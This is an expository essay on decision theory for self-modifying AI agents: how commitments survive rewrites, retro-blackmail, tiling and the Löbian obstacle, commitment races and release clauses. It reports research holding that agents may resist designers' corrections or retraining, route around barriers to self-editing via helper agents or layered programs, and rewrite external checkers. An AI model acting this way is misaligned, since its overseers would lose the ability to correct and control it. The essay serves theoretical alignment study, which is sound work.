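An agent that doubts it will carry out its policy, and has no barrier or deposit to rely on, may still be able to change its own program. In the desert, the hitchhiker could delete the procedure that compares paying with keeping the money and install one that simply pays. This would require no third party and no money in advance. But once in town, the hitchhiker can edit the program again, and would save $1,000 by restoring the old procedure.

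### Rewriting before the prediction

A causal decision theorist has good reason to rewrite itself when the rewrite will affect what others do. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma in which a causal decision theorist will play against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

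1. At time 1, the agent can rewrite itself.
2. At time 2, someone copies it.
3. At time 3, the agent and the copy can each rewrite themselves.
4. At time 4, they play.

At time 1, the agent rewrites itself to cooperate. The copy will inherit the new program, so the rewrite causes both of them to cooperate, and the agent gets 2 instead of 1. If it misses this chance, it won't rewrite itself to cooperate at time 3, because changing its own program no longer changes the copy's, and it gets 1 more by defecting whatever the copy does. Its preferences are the same at both times, but its actions have different effects.

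Soares and Fallenstein generalize this. At any time *t*, a causal decision theorist would rewrite itself to follow, from then on, the policy that has the best effects if adopted at *t*. The new version does well in prediction problems that start after *t*, but no better than before in those that had already started. So the hitchhiker will rewrite itself if the driver is going to read its program when he pulls over. But if the driver bought a copy of its factory code last year and predicts from that, nothing the hitchhiker does in the desert can change the copy, so a causal decision theorist expects a rewrite to cost it $1,000 and gain it nothing.

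Soares and Fallenstein argue that anyone who has an agent's original code can put the agent in an old problem whenever they like. An agent that handles all the new problems could perhaps live with a few old ones, but their argument implies that it can't count on facing only a few.

### Retro-blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein's retro-blackmail problem is a variant of a simpler one, in which an honest researcher who is very good at predicting AI systems has written a computer virus. If the virus activates, he and a wealthy AI system will each lose at least $150 million. After he releases it, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the system can stop it only by paying him $100 million. He is cautious, so he releases the virus only if confident that the system will pay.

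Once the virus is out, a causal decision theorist pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. A system that was sure to refuse would never face the demand. A causal decision theorist that could rewrite itself before the researcher obtained its code would therefore make itself refuse.

In retro-blackmail, the researcher already has the system's original code. He knows the system can still rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus, so he has to work out from the original code whether it will.

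1. The researcher's prediction depends on the original code, which the system can no longer change. Rewriting itself now therefore has no effect on the prediction.
2. If he predicts that the system will refuse, he won't release the virus, and the rewrite makes no difference.
3. If he predicts that the system will pay, he will release the virus. The system then loses $150 million if it has rewritten itself to refuse, and $100 million if it hasn't.
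4. The rewrite can therefore only do harm, so the system leaves its program alone.

The researcher finds this same reasoning in the original code. He concludes that the system will pay, releases the virus and collects $100 million.

If the system thinks there is a probability *q* that he will predict payment, the rewrite seems to cost it $50 million × *q*. Soares and Fallenstein note that *q* could be 1. In that case, the system would pay $49 million to stop anyone from installing the patch that would have protected it.

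Each step is correct about causes, but the argument leaves out a connection that isn't causal. The system's reasoning is the same calculation that the researcher traces in the original code, so both must reach the same result. If the calculation ends in a rewrite, the researcher sees this and doesn't deploy the virus. A functional decision theorist takes this into account, compares losing nothing with losing $100 million, and rewrites itself. According to Soares and Fallenstein, choosing a policy as if the agent hadn't yet seen the evidence is not enough here, because an updateless agent that counts only causal effects still pays. They also admit that nobody had yet found a fully satisfactory way to calculate the non-causal effects of a decision.

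The researcher doesn't have to be a perfect predictor. Suppose he is right with probability *r* and releases the virus whenever he predicts payment. A system that would pay loses $100 million × *r* on average, and one that would refuse loses $150 million × (1 − *r*). Refusing is better if *r* is above 0.6. If the system has learned a great deal since its creation, the researcher may not be able to predict its choice from its original code with more than 60% accuracy, and then the causal decision theorist's answer does no harm.

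Soares and Fallenstein use retro-blackmail to argue that engineers can't leave an AI system to repair its own decision theory. A causal decision theorist will change itself only to handle future problems. But its designers can protect it from retro-blackmail because they act before the original code exists.

### Why an agent would keep its goals

A rewrite binds an agent only if the later self leaves it in place. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a conference talk transcript, Omohundro (2009) gives a reason to think an agent will leave its goals alone. If a chess robot replaced its goal of winning at chess, it would win fewer games. That is a bad result by its current goal, so it doesn't make the change.

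*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) makes this argument precise and finds that it works only for some agents. In the paper's model, with every action the agent also chooses the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. The paper compares three kinds of agents.

- A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by the goals it will have then. If a hedonistic chess program finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to the maximum whatever happens, it uses the bug, because its later self will be perfectly satisfied.
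- An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its present goals but assumes that its present policy will stay in charge. It sees no difference between rewriting itself and not doing so, and may damage itself by accident.
- A "realistic" agent also judges by its present goals, but foresees that the new program will make its later choices. It can tell that it would play worse chess after using the bug, so it doesn't use it.

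Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, all its later actions will be optimal by its original goals, however often it rewrites itself. It may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion for agents that rewrite themselves only for a definite gain. The later theorem also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

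### Which commitments this protects

Suppose two realistic hitchhikers rewrote themselves in the desert and have now reached town. The first cares only about its money and its survival, and it installed a rule that makes it pay the driver because that would get it a ride. Its goals haven't changed, and deleting the rule would now save it $1,000, so it deletes the rule.

The second hitchhiker changed its goals by adding a term to its utility function that counts breaking its promise as a loss of $1,500. It could delete this term too, but its successor (the version that results from the change) would then keep the driver's money. The hitchhiker judges that outcome by its current goals, so it counts a gain of $1,000 from keeping the money and a loss of $1,500 from breaking the promise. It therefore leaves the term in place and pays.

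An agent that preserves its goals therefore protects a commitment that is one of those goals, but drops a commitment that only serves them once it stops being useful. The first hitchhiker could delete its rule, keep the money, and reinstall the rule before the next driver came along, so expecting to need more rides from drivers who read its program doesn't give it a reason to keep the rule. The rule is safe only if drivers can also see a record of past changes.

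The second hitchhiker changed its goals, although agents usually have good reason to keep them. Omohundro mentions an exception of this kind, which he credits to Carl Shulman. An agent in a conflict can add a desire for retribution to its utility function and show the new function to its opponents. If this deters them, the change serves the agent's old goals better than keeping them would have.

Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that what the agent observes depends on its actions in the world and not on how it has rewritten itself. A driver who reads the hitchhiker's program before deciding whether to stop breaks that assumption. In town, nobody is reading the program any more, so the assumption holds and the agent won't change its goal back. Changing goals is a strong way to commit because the agent needs a reason to do it only once, and afterwards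 the new goal gives it a reason to keep that goal.

The same exception can work against the commitment. Suppose a stranger in town can read the hitchhiker's program and offers it $5,000 to delete the term before it has paid the driver. By its present goals, the hitchhiker would gain $5,000 from the stranger, keep the $1,000 it owes the driver, and lose $1,500 for breaking its promise, so it accepts. It would have refused only if the term were worth more than $6,000.

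The wording of the goal matters too. Omohundro thinks it is hopeless to stop a capable agent from changing itself in ways that serve its goals, because it will treat any barrier as a problem to solve. If its designers make it hate editing its own code, it might build a second agent to do what it can't, or run an editable program on top of the fixed one. A hitchhiker whose goal is never to keep a driver's money *itself* might likewise create a helper program to keep the money. If the goal is instead that the driver gets his $1,000, a helper that kept the money would defeat it.

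Goal preservation protects bad goals as well as good ones. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent with a badly specified utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. The agent may also rewrite itself to stop learning if learning would change its goals.

### Agents that make small mistakes

The theorem applies to agents that always pick the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens when each choice can fall short of the best by a small amount ε. Their agent gets between 0 and 1 units of utility at each step and multiplies the value of later utility by γ for every step of delay, so the most it can look forward to is 1/(1 − γ). They found that after *t* steps of possible rewriting, the agent may have lost up to

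min(ε/γ^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − γ))

Suppose ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9. The agent's future is then worth at most 10. The possible loss starts at 0.01 and grows by a factor of 1/0.9 at each step, so by step 67 the agent may have lost all of that value.

This happens because the agent gives distant damage almost no weight when it chooses a rewrite. A loss of 10 that is 66 steps away counts as 10 × 0.9^66, or slightly less than 0.01, so the agent can accept the rewrite and stay within its margin of error. With γ at 0.99, the loss takes more than 900 steps to become total.

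A promise to act far in the future is especially easy to lose this way. Suppose the second hitchhiker has promised to pay in 100 steps. Its aversion to breaking the promise is worth $1,500 when payment is due, but with γ at 0.9, that counts as about four cents today. The hitchhiker could accidentally accept a rewrite that destroyed its payment routine because the new code was very slightly faster.

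Tětek and colleagues also considered agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong beliefs, goals or discount rates. Those agents may do badly, but being able to rewrite themselves doesn't make their worst case worse. So poor choices are more dangerous to a self-modifying agent than poor information. These worst-case results assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time and that nobody corrects it. A real agent with the same margin of error might lose value much more slowly, or not at all.

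### What an agent can prove about its successor

Even an agent that chooses carefully may be unable to foresee what a rewrite will do. If it could predict every choice of a more capable successor, it would have little need for the successor. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use the term "Vingean Principle" for the requirement that an account of trust between versions allow for an earlier version that can't predict what the later one will do. The earlier version must instead rely on general facts about how its successor reasons.

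*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, studies agents that require proof of such facts. The obstacle comes from Löb's theorem, which says that a formal system can prove a statement S whenever it can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true."

1. Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved, in a formal system T, that the act is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system.
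2. It can't check the successor's acts one by one, so it tries to prove that any act the successor proves to be safe really is safe.
3. T must therefore prove, for every act, "if there is a proof in T that this act is safe, then it is safe."
4. By Löb's theorem, T can then prove that every act is safe, including disastrous ones.
5. So if T proves only true statements, it can't prove what the agent needs, and the agent can't approve the successor.

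This can happen even when the successor is identical to the agent. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a machine considering rewriting its code can't even confirm that its present reasoning is sound. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that the standard logics of knowledge and belief in game theory, computer science and philosophy become inconsistent when the agents they describe can reason about themselves, and proposes two logics that avoid this.

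*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a LessWrong essay, claims that the problem disappears if the agent believes, without proof, that its logic is sound, because it will then trust a proof in that logic whoever finds it. A critic replied that this belief gives the agent a new, stronger system, which trusts the old one but still doesn't trust itself. The agent can approve a successor that uses the old system, but that successor can't approve another like itself. With ten such layers of belief, an agent could approve ten generations of successors, each with a weaker system than the last, but the tenth couldn't approve another.

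The obstacle is less serious for a narrow commitment. The hitchhiker only needs to know whether its successor will pay $1,000, not whether everything the successor proves is true. If the hitchhiker copies its payment routine unchanged and nothing else in the successor can edit or interrupt that routine, a proof about a small piece of code is enough. *Paradoxes of rational agency* similarly suggests restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. The obstacle is harder to avoid with a commitment to "treat drivers fairly", because the successor has to interpret it, and the agent then depends on all of the successor's reasoning.

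### Trust without proof

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing, in 2013, that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for agents that reason with probabilities. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed a detailed theory of such agents in *Logical Induction* (2016). A logical inductor is a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or disprove them, and improves those probabilities as it runs. Roughly, nobody can keep winning money from it with bets that are easy to compute.

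Claims about what a program will do are often mathematical statements, so an agent could use a logical inductor to study its own code. Suppose the hitchhiker reasons as a logical inductor and gives a credence of 0.3 to the claim that its new payment routine works. Its credence would be at least 0.95 on the assumption that tomorrow, after more thought, it will believe the claim is more than 95% likely. It treats its future belief as good evidence because it expects to change its mind only for good reasons. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) adds that a logical inductor doesn't expect its future beliefs to be wrong, on balance, in any particular direction.

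This trust avoids paradox because it is slightly imprecise. One example is the sentence "my future credence in this sentence will be less than 0.5." A logical inductor that supposes its future credence will be exactly 0.5 gives the sentence a very low credence, because the sentence would then be false. If the inductor supposes only that its future credence will be extremely close to 0.5, the sentence could be true or false, and the inductor gives it a credence of roughly 0.5. An agent that requires proof cannot be imprecise in this way.

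An agent that reasons this way can approve a successor without first proving that the successor's logic is sound. But trusting a later self's beliefs is different from trusting its choices. The hitchhiker in the desert can be confident that it will know exactly what paying would cost once it reaches town, and therefore expect to keep the money. The result also concerns one reasoning process that thinks for longer, so it doesn't show that the agent can trust a successor whose reasoning it has replaced. It also describes only the long run, and Demski and colleagues warn that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything.

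### When an agent has no reason to change itself

Demski and colleagues say that an earlier version of an agent trusts a later one if, given a particular set of possible modifications, it wouldn't prefer to modify the later version. A group of properties "tiles" if each version that has them trusts the later versions that have them. A single property rarely tiles by itself. For example, if an agent keeps its promises only because of how it weighs evidence, its way of weighing evidence has to persist too.

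Causal decision theory doesn't tile, because an agent that uses it would choose to replace it when about to face Newcomb's problem. Updateless decision theory looks more promising, since an agent that uses it already acts the way it would have wanted to commit to acting. Demski and colleagues prove tiling results for two versions of updateless decision theory.

UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once. If the agent's payoff depends only on its outward behavior, then for every policy that includes a rewrite, another policy produces the same behavior without one, so a rewrite is never strictly better. Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying. An agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later self, and no realistic agent could do the calculation.

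UDT 1.0 chooses each act separately, when the situation comes up. This is more realistic, but the agent can fail to coordinate with itself. In one example, it presses a red or a green button, then forgets its choice and is told to choose again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it assigns probability *p* to the other choice being red, pressing red is worth $5 × *p* and pressing green $10 × (1 − *p*). It therefore presses red if *p* is above 2/3, and may end up with $5 instead of $10. An agent like this would gain by rewriting itself into the other version.

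The main theorem for UDT 1.0 therefore assumes that the agent expects no such failures of coordination. It also assumes the following.

- Each rewrite changes what the agent does in one situation only, and can't trigger further rewrites.
- A rewrite that forces a later act has the same value as already being an agent that would do that act.
- The agent knows what procedure it will use to make later choices, though not what it will choose.
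- The agent doesn't underestimate how good its best later choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

Under these assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. An updateless hitchhiker would not need to rewrite itself in the desert to make sure it paid, and would have no reason to rewrite itself in town to avoid paying. An agent with full access to its own code needs this property to stay committed.

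The theorem's assumptions are very strong, and Demski and colleagues describe their proofs as sketches. The stranger who offers $5,000 for deleting a promise breaks the second assumption, because he rewards the rewrite itself. The theorem also allows any rewrite that the agent considers exactly as good as no rewrite, so the agent could delete a commitment it wrongly thinks it will never need.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption about chess-like foresight. If the agent underestimates the value of its best later choice by at most ε, a rewrite can look better than no rewrite by at most that same ε. But an agent that always has some error may always see a small advantage in rewriting itself, so the errors must shrink towards zero as the agent learns.

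### Surviving many rewrites

A commitment has to survive every rewrite between the promise and the act, just as a secret key has to survive every attempt to extract it. Let *p*ₙ be the chance that the *n*th rewrite destroys the commitment, given that it survived all the earlier ones. The chance that it survives *N* rewrites is

(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*_N)

If each rewrite has a 1% chance of destroying the commitment, the chance that it survives 500 rewrites is 0.99^500, or about 0.66%, even though the risk at each step seems acceptable. For a 90% chance of survival, the risk per rewrite would have to be about 0.02%.

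If the chance of loss instead starts at 1% and halves each time, the commitment has at least a 98% chance of lasting forever. The chance that it is ever lost can't be more than the sum of the separate chances, and 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … never exceeds 2%.

A commitment has some chance of lasting through endless rewrites only if the chances of losing it at each rewrite have a finite sum and none of them is 100%. If the sum is infinite, the chance of survival falls to zero, because it can't be more than e^(−sum). For example, if the chances of loss are 1%, 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on, they shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so the chance of survival still falls to zero.

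| Chance of loss at the *n*th rewrite | Survives 10 rewrites | Survives 500 | Survives 1,000,000 | Survives forever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.904 | 0.007 | almost 0 | 0 |
| 1% divided by *n* | 0.971 | 0.934 | 0.866 | 0 |
| 1%, halving each time | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.980 |

The commitment in the middle row is certain to fail eventually, but its chance of survival stays above one half for about 10^30 rewrites. "Forever" therefore seems to be a misleading standard. Someone who relies on an agent for ten years should add up the losses over the rewrites they expect in that time.

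An agent can't keep halving the losses for long by testing alone. If it runs 300 independent trials of its successor and sees no failures, it can be about 95% confident that the successor fails less than 1% of the time. To be as confident of a rate halved 20 times, it would need about 315 million trials without a failure.

It is easier for an agent to keep a commitment if it leaves that part of itself unchanged when it rewrites the rest. If the agent copies the same payment routine into each successor with the same tool, most of the risk is in the first few copies. A tool that has worked 50 times probably has no serious flaw, so later copies can add much less risk than the first.

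An outside system can also compare each successor with a stored record of the commitment and restore anything that is missing. If this catches 99% of losses, a 1% chance of loss per rewrite falls to 0.01%, and the chance of the commitment surviving 500 rewrites rises from 0.0066 to about 0.95. These figures assume that the agent cannot rewrite the checker. If it can, the calculation must also include the chance that a rewrite damages the checker.

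### The later self of a language-model agent

For an agent built on a language model, "the later self" can mean at least three things. It can be a later context, in which the same model starts again with new text, a copy running at the same time in another conversation, or a model with retrained weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds).

A commitment may carry over to some of an agent's later contexts, copies and retrained versions but not others. Suppose an agent promises a driver that it will send him $1,000 next month. A later context uses the same weights, but it contains the promise only if a note or memory system supplies it. A copy talking to someone else may have access to the same bank account but no information about the driver. A retrained model may respond differently to the same note.

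The driver needs to combine these possibilities. Suppose the note has a 98% chance of reaching the later context, and the present model would act on it 95% of the time. There is a 30% chance that the developer will have replaced the model by then, and the replacement would act on the note 80% of the time. If neither model would pay without the note, the agent's reliability is 0.98 × (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.8), or about 0.89.

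Goal preservation gives little protection against retraining, because the developer makes the change. Everitt and colleagues' model covers only changes an agent makes to itself. An agent's goals might give it a reason to resist retraining, but not control over its weights.

A model can write down a promise in a note to itself at any time, but anyone who can edit the notes, possibly including the model, can cancel the promise. A disposition in the weights is present in every context and every copy of the model, but a model that can't train itself can't put a new promise there. If a promise to pay has to survive retraining, it is more secure in separate software that makes the payment whichever model is running.

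The 2025 and 2026 experiments in which language models played games with readable strategies don't measure how well a model keeps its own commitments. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's rules enforced each program, and the model in Glass's game carried out strategies that other players had supposedly written. To measure a model's reliability, researchers would have to let it make a commitment, give a later context, copy or retrained version something to gain by breaking it, and count how often each kept it. They would also need a control group of models that had made no commitment. If 95% of the models that promised to pay did so, but 93% of those that made no promise also paid, the promise would have made little difference.

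## When a commitment should give way to new information

Even if engineers could build a commitment that survived every temptation, rewrite and round of retraining, they might not want one that firm. Suppose a defender sets up a machine that retaliates automatically against any attack. As long as its sensors are right, potential attackers stay away. But if it mistakes a flock of birds for missiles, it starts a war that the defender would have avoided by keeping the choice of whether to retaliate.

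Let B be what an agent gains by binding itself when things go as it foresaw, L what it loses by being bound when they don't, and *p* the chance that they don't. On average, binding is worth

(1 − *p*)B − *p*L

This is positive only if

*p* < B/(B + L)

If B is 10 and L is 90, the defender should bind itself only if the chance of a false alarm is below 0.1.

The chance of a surprise grows with the length of the commitment. At 1% a month, it reaches 9.6% after ten months and 10.5% after eleven. A commitment with these stakes is worth making for ten months but not for eleven, unless the longer one brings a larger gain. An agent can estimate the chance of surprises it hasn't thought of by checking how often similar commitments met with one. If 3 of the last 20 did, *p* is about 0.15, which is too high for this commitment.

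### When free information does harm

An agent that acts alone should usually wait until it knows more before binding itself. Suppose *p* is exactly 0.1, so binding gains nothing on average. If the defender could first find out, without giving anything up, whether a false alarm was coming, it would bind itself only when none was, and would gain 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average.

The value-of-information theorem generalizes this. For an agent that maximizes expected utility, free information never makes the expected result worse.

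1. Before it looks, the agent has some best act, *a*.
2. Whatever it learns, it can still do *a*.
3. It will do something else only if that is better given what it has learned.
4. So, averaged over everything it might learn, looking first is at least as good as doing *a* at once.

The proof assumes that nobody else behaves differently because the agent is going to look, which fails when someone can predict how the agent will react. An evidential decision theorist does well in Newcomb's problem by taking only the second box, which is opaque. If both boxes are transparent, it sees the money and takes both. The predictor foresees this and usually leaves the second box empty, which costs the agent $979,000 on average. The agent should therefore be willing to pay up to that much for a blindfold.

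### Commitment races

When two agents can each read or predict the other, an agent that learns its rival has committed to an aggressive policy does best to give way. Each would therefore like to commit before it learns anything about the other. Daniel Kokotajlo named this problem the commitment race. Macé, Clifton and Kollin worry in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) that such a race could push early AI systems into committing before they have thought carefully.

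The game of chicken shows how a race can go wrong. Each agent gets the following, depending on what it and the other do.

| | Other swerves | Other dares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swerve | −0.5 | −1 |
| Dare | 0 | −10 |

Before they play, each agent can commit to daring without looking at the other, or wait and look.

1. If one commits and the other waits, the one that waited sees the commitment and swerves. They get 0 and −1.
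2. If both wait, they toss a coin to decide who swerves, and each gets −0.5 on average.
3. If both commit, they crash, and each gets −10.
4. Suppose each thinks there is a 4% chance that the other will commit. Committing is then worth 0.04 × −10 = −0.4, and waiting is worth 0.04 × −1 + 0.96 × −0.5 = −0.52.
5. Both therefore commit, and both get −10.

An agent prefers to commit whenever it thinks the chance that the other will commit is below 1/19. If both agents knew each other's true chance of committing, the race would do little damage. In the equilibrium where each commits one time in 19, they crash about once in 361 games and average −0.53, barely worse than if both had waited. Nearly all the harm in the example comes from the agents misjudging how likely the other is to commit, and an agent that hurries to commit has the least time to correct such mistakes.

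"Before" here refers to what an agent knows, not to time. An agent that simulates its rival, or just thinks hard about the game, may work out that the rival has committed, and will then have a reason to swerve. So agents in this race benefit from committing before they think about the game, as well as before they observe their rival.

Bargaining has the same structure. If two agents must split $10 and each has committed to accepting no less than $6, neither gets anything. An agent can discourage such demands without refusing them every time. Suppose it considers $5 each fair. If it accepts a demand for $6 with probability just below 5/6, the other agent expects slightly less than $5 from making that demand, and so gains nothing by committing to it first. But this depends on both agents agreeing on what is fair. If the other agent sincerely thinks $6 is its fair share, they will end up with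 nothing about one time in six.

### Soto's trade-off

Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a 2024 LessWrong essay, that updateless decision theory doesn't make an agent safe from such races. An agent using this theory follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations. For every piece of information, it must still choose whether to let its later acts depend on it. Doing so lets the agent respond well to more situations, but also lets others exploit its responses. Ignoring the information prevents that kind of exploitation, but in a game of Chicken the agent may then drive straight at a driver who will never swerve.

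One commenter illustrated this with HawkBot, a program that never swerves. If you would swerve against it, your opponents will turn themselves into HawkBot, but if you wouldn't, you are more or less HawkBot yourself and will crash when you meet another one.

Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant. It responds to news as its past self would have wanted, so learning something can't make it act against its own plan. Soto agreed, and said his question was whether an agent should *use* information rather than whether it should have it. An updateless agent decides this from its prior (the credences it started with), and two agents with different priors can choose conflicting policies. Both drivers in the game of chicken could be fully updateless and still crash, because each started out 96% sure that the other would wait.

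An agent can't avoid this problem by learning everything first and then deciding what to ignore. As Soto points out, that decision would itself depend on everything the agent had learned, so others could exploit it too.

Greater intelligence may not help agents cooperate either. Soto compares a fixed task, such as beating a human at Go, with beating a copy of yourself, which gets no easier as you improve. Smarter agents will find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to cheat each other. It is an open question which will improve faster, and Soto says only that he has seen no convincing argument that cooperation will.

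Another commenter proposed that agents should use whatever they work out by thinking but act as if they had not yet made their observations. Thinking would then never leave an agent worse off by its own standards, and races would have a natural end. The agent would still pay the driver in town, because it would act as if it had not yet observed its arrival. Soto replied that the line between calculation and observation isn't sharp, and that agents who ignored the rule might exploit those who followed it. The commenter accepted that his agent would lose some value in rare cases. That loss seems acceptable, although it would be greater in a world with many rivals who had committed before they thought.

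The trade-off applies in principle to all new information, but in most cases the agent gains nothing by keeping to its commitment. If the hitchhiker learns that a bridge is out, nobody profits from predicting that it will take another road, so it should use the information. Soto himself thinks it very likely that almost all deliberation is mostly safe. Information is dangerous when someone else could gain from the agent acting on it, as with the news that it has reached town or that a rival has committed.

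### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

An updateless agent's prior may also leave out a possibility. Conditionalization can't fix this, because an agent that was certain of "X or Y" must keep giving any third possibility a credence of 0.

Macé and colleagues study this gap with a game of chicken in which a predictor moves first and Alice sees his move before making her own. She gets 0 if he swerves and she dares, −1 if he dares and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor foresees her policy perfectly and swerves if she would dare whatever he did. At first, Alice hasn't considered that a predictor might dare regardless of her policy, so she commits to daring. Then she sees him dare, and it occurs to her that he might be "crazy" in this way.

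A "closed-minded" agent ignores the new possibility and crashes. This policy may not be well defined, since an agent can discover that the act it planned is impossible. An "open-minded" agent asks what prior it should have had if it had known of the possibility, then follows the policy that was best under that prior. If Alice thinks she should have given crazy predictors a probability of *c*, daring had an expected value of −10*c* and swerving had a value of −1, so she swerves if *c* is above 0.1. This threshold equals B/(B + L), because compared with swerving, daring gains her 1 against a normal predictor and loses her 9 against a crazy one.

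When Alice sees the predictor dare, she can be sure he is crazy, because a normal predictor would have swerved. An ordinary agent would react to this by swerving. But if Alice decides that *c*, the prior probability that he is crazy, should have been 0.05, she keeps to her policy and crashes, because daring was still the better choice at the start.

A normal predictor can take advantage of Alice's open-mindedness. If he foresees that she will swerve once she thinks of crazy predictors, he can dare in order to make her think of them.

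| Alice's policy | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed-minded | 0 | −10 |
| Open-minded, with *c* above 0.1 | −1 | −1 |

Macé and colleagues also describe an agent that refuses to revise whenever revising would let others exploit it. In this game, that agent would keep daring and crash into every crazy predictor. They prefer the agent that can be exploited, because it is still doing what was best from the start, judged by the prior it now accepts.

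In the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness*, one reader objected that any power to revoke a commitment loses value in the game of chicken, because a rational opponent will commit in the meantime. The reader suggested that Alice could instead give some credence from the start to "something I haven't thought of". Macé and colleagues agreed that she should, but replied that she would still have to decide what to do once she had thought of something specific.

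Kokotajlo thought the race would start again, because if agents revise their priors when they meet unexpected behavior, others can behave unexpectedly on purpose, for instance by making a threat nobody had considered. Macé and colleagues replied that Alice is no worse off than if she had known about crazy predictors all along, since she would have swerved then too. Kokotajlo asked how this differed from ordinary exploitation, in which someone threatens you because they have learned that you give in to threats.

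The reply seems right about Alice's prior but doesn't remove the incentive to threaten her. An agent that can be exploited in this way should at least ask who benefits from its discovery. It can take the idea of crazy predictors at face value if it thinks of them on its own, but it has more reason to keep its commitment if its opponent has just done something to suggest the idea.

It is also unclear how an agent should determine what its prior should have been. Macé and colleagues leave the method open, though their theory needs one. In the example, Alice should swerve if she uses the principle of indifference, which would give crazy predictors a probability of 1/2, but she should dare if she studies how such predictors could come to exist and arrives at a probability of 1/1,000. An agent that wants to back out could therefore choose whichever method justifies doing so. An agent might also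 prefer to stop revising its policy permanently, because a fixed policy is easier for others to simulate and so makes a more effective commitment.

### Release clauses

An earlier self can leave its later self less to decide by writing the exceptions into the commitment. *Empty Commitments* (2026), a paper about agents that promise what they cannot deliver, includes exceptions in its definition of a commitment. A debtor owes a creditor a certain action, once some condition holds and within a set period, unless something releases the debtor. For the hitchhiker, the action is paying $1,000, the condition is arriving in town, and the period might be one day. The hard part is specifying what would release the hitchhiker from paying.

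A good release clause can make a commitment worthwhile when a rigid one is not. Suppose a commitment gains B = 10 in ordinary cases and loses L = 90 after a bad surprise, which has a 20% chance of happening. A rigid commitment is then worth 8 − 18 = −10. Now add a clause that releases the agent in 90% of bad surprises but also wrongly releases it in 5% of ordinary cases, forfeiting the gain. The commitment is now worth 0.8 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 90 = 5.8. If wrongful releases rise to 80% of ordinary cases, the value falls to −0.2. It would turn negative at a lower rate if outsiders noticed how often the agent got out of its commitments and stopped relying on them.

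The simplest arrangement is to let the person who is owed something decide whether the commitment still holds. If only the driver can cancel the hitchhiker's promise to pay, the hitchhiker can't invent an excuse to break it. But a driver who had sabotaged the hitchhiker's car would still demand payment.

A commitment can also depend on what others commit to, as with the programs that cooperate only with copies of themselves. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that such commitments require players to reveal their commitments or source code, which may be impractical.

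### Release by agreement

Two agents that have committed to incompatible demands can avoid deadlock if each has also committed to a procedure for renegotiating. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) analyses this for programs that read each other's code. In its example, two AI assistants choose a time for their owners to meet. If both name slot 1, the first owner gets a payoff of 3 and the second gets 1. Slot 2 gives them 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives them 1 each. If the assistants name different slots, the owners don't meet and both get 0. Each assistant insists on its owner's favourite slot, so both owners get 0.

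A renegotiating program works as follows.

1. It has a default, which here is to insist on its owner's favourite slot.
2. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it plays its default.
3. If so, it works out what the two defaults would produce together.
4. If both programs would replace that result with the same improvement, they do so. Otherwise, they play their defaults.

If both assistants would replace a failed meeting with slot 3, each owner gets 1 instead of 0. Neither assistant can release itself from its commitment, because the outcome changes only if both programs specify the same improvement.

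Being willing to compromise on slot 3 does not weaken an assistant's demand, because it gives the other assistant no extra reward for holding out. The other assistant gets its owner 1 whether it gives in or holds out and then renegotiates to slot 3. If the programs instead replaced a failed meeting with a coin toss between slots 1 and 2, holding out would be worth 2 on average, and neither assistant would ever give in.

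The two assistants may still disagree about which improvement to accept. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program announce a set of results it would accept, which can depend on what the other would accept. The programs then pick a result from the overlap. The paper proves that each player then has no reason to refuse at least the worst payoff it could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where no player can do better without another doing worse. This payoff is 1 each in the example, and the paper also shows that renegotiation can't guarantee more.

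The result depends on the players being certain that nobody will punish a program for being willing to renegotiate. An opponent who took that willingness as a sign of weakness could punish the program for it. The programs must also be readable and run as written.

### Who interprets the clause

A release clause is weakest when the later self interprets it. A hitchhiker that has promised to pay a driver $1,000 "unless the driver has treated me unfairly" can keep the money by deciding that the driver was unfair, perhaps because he took a slow road.

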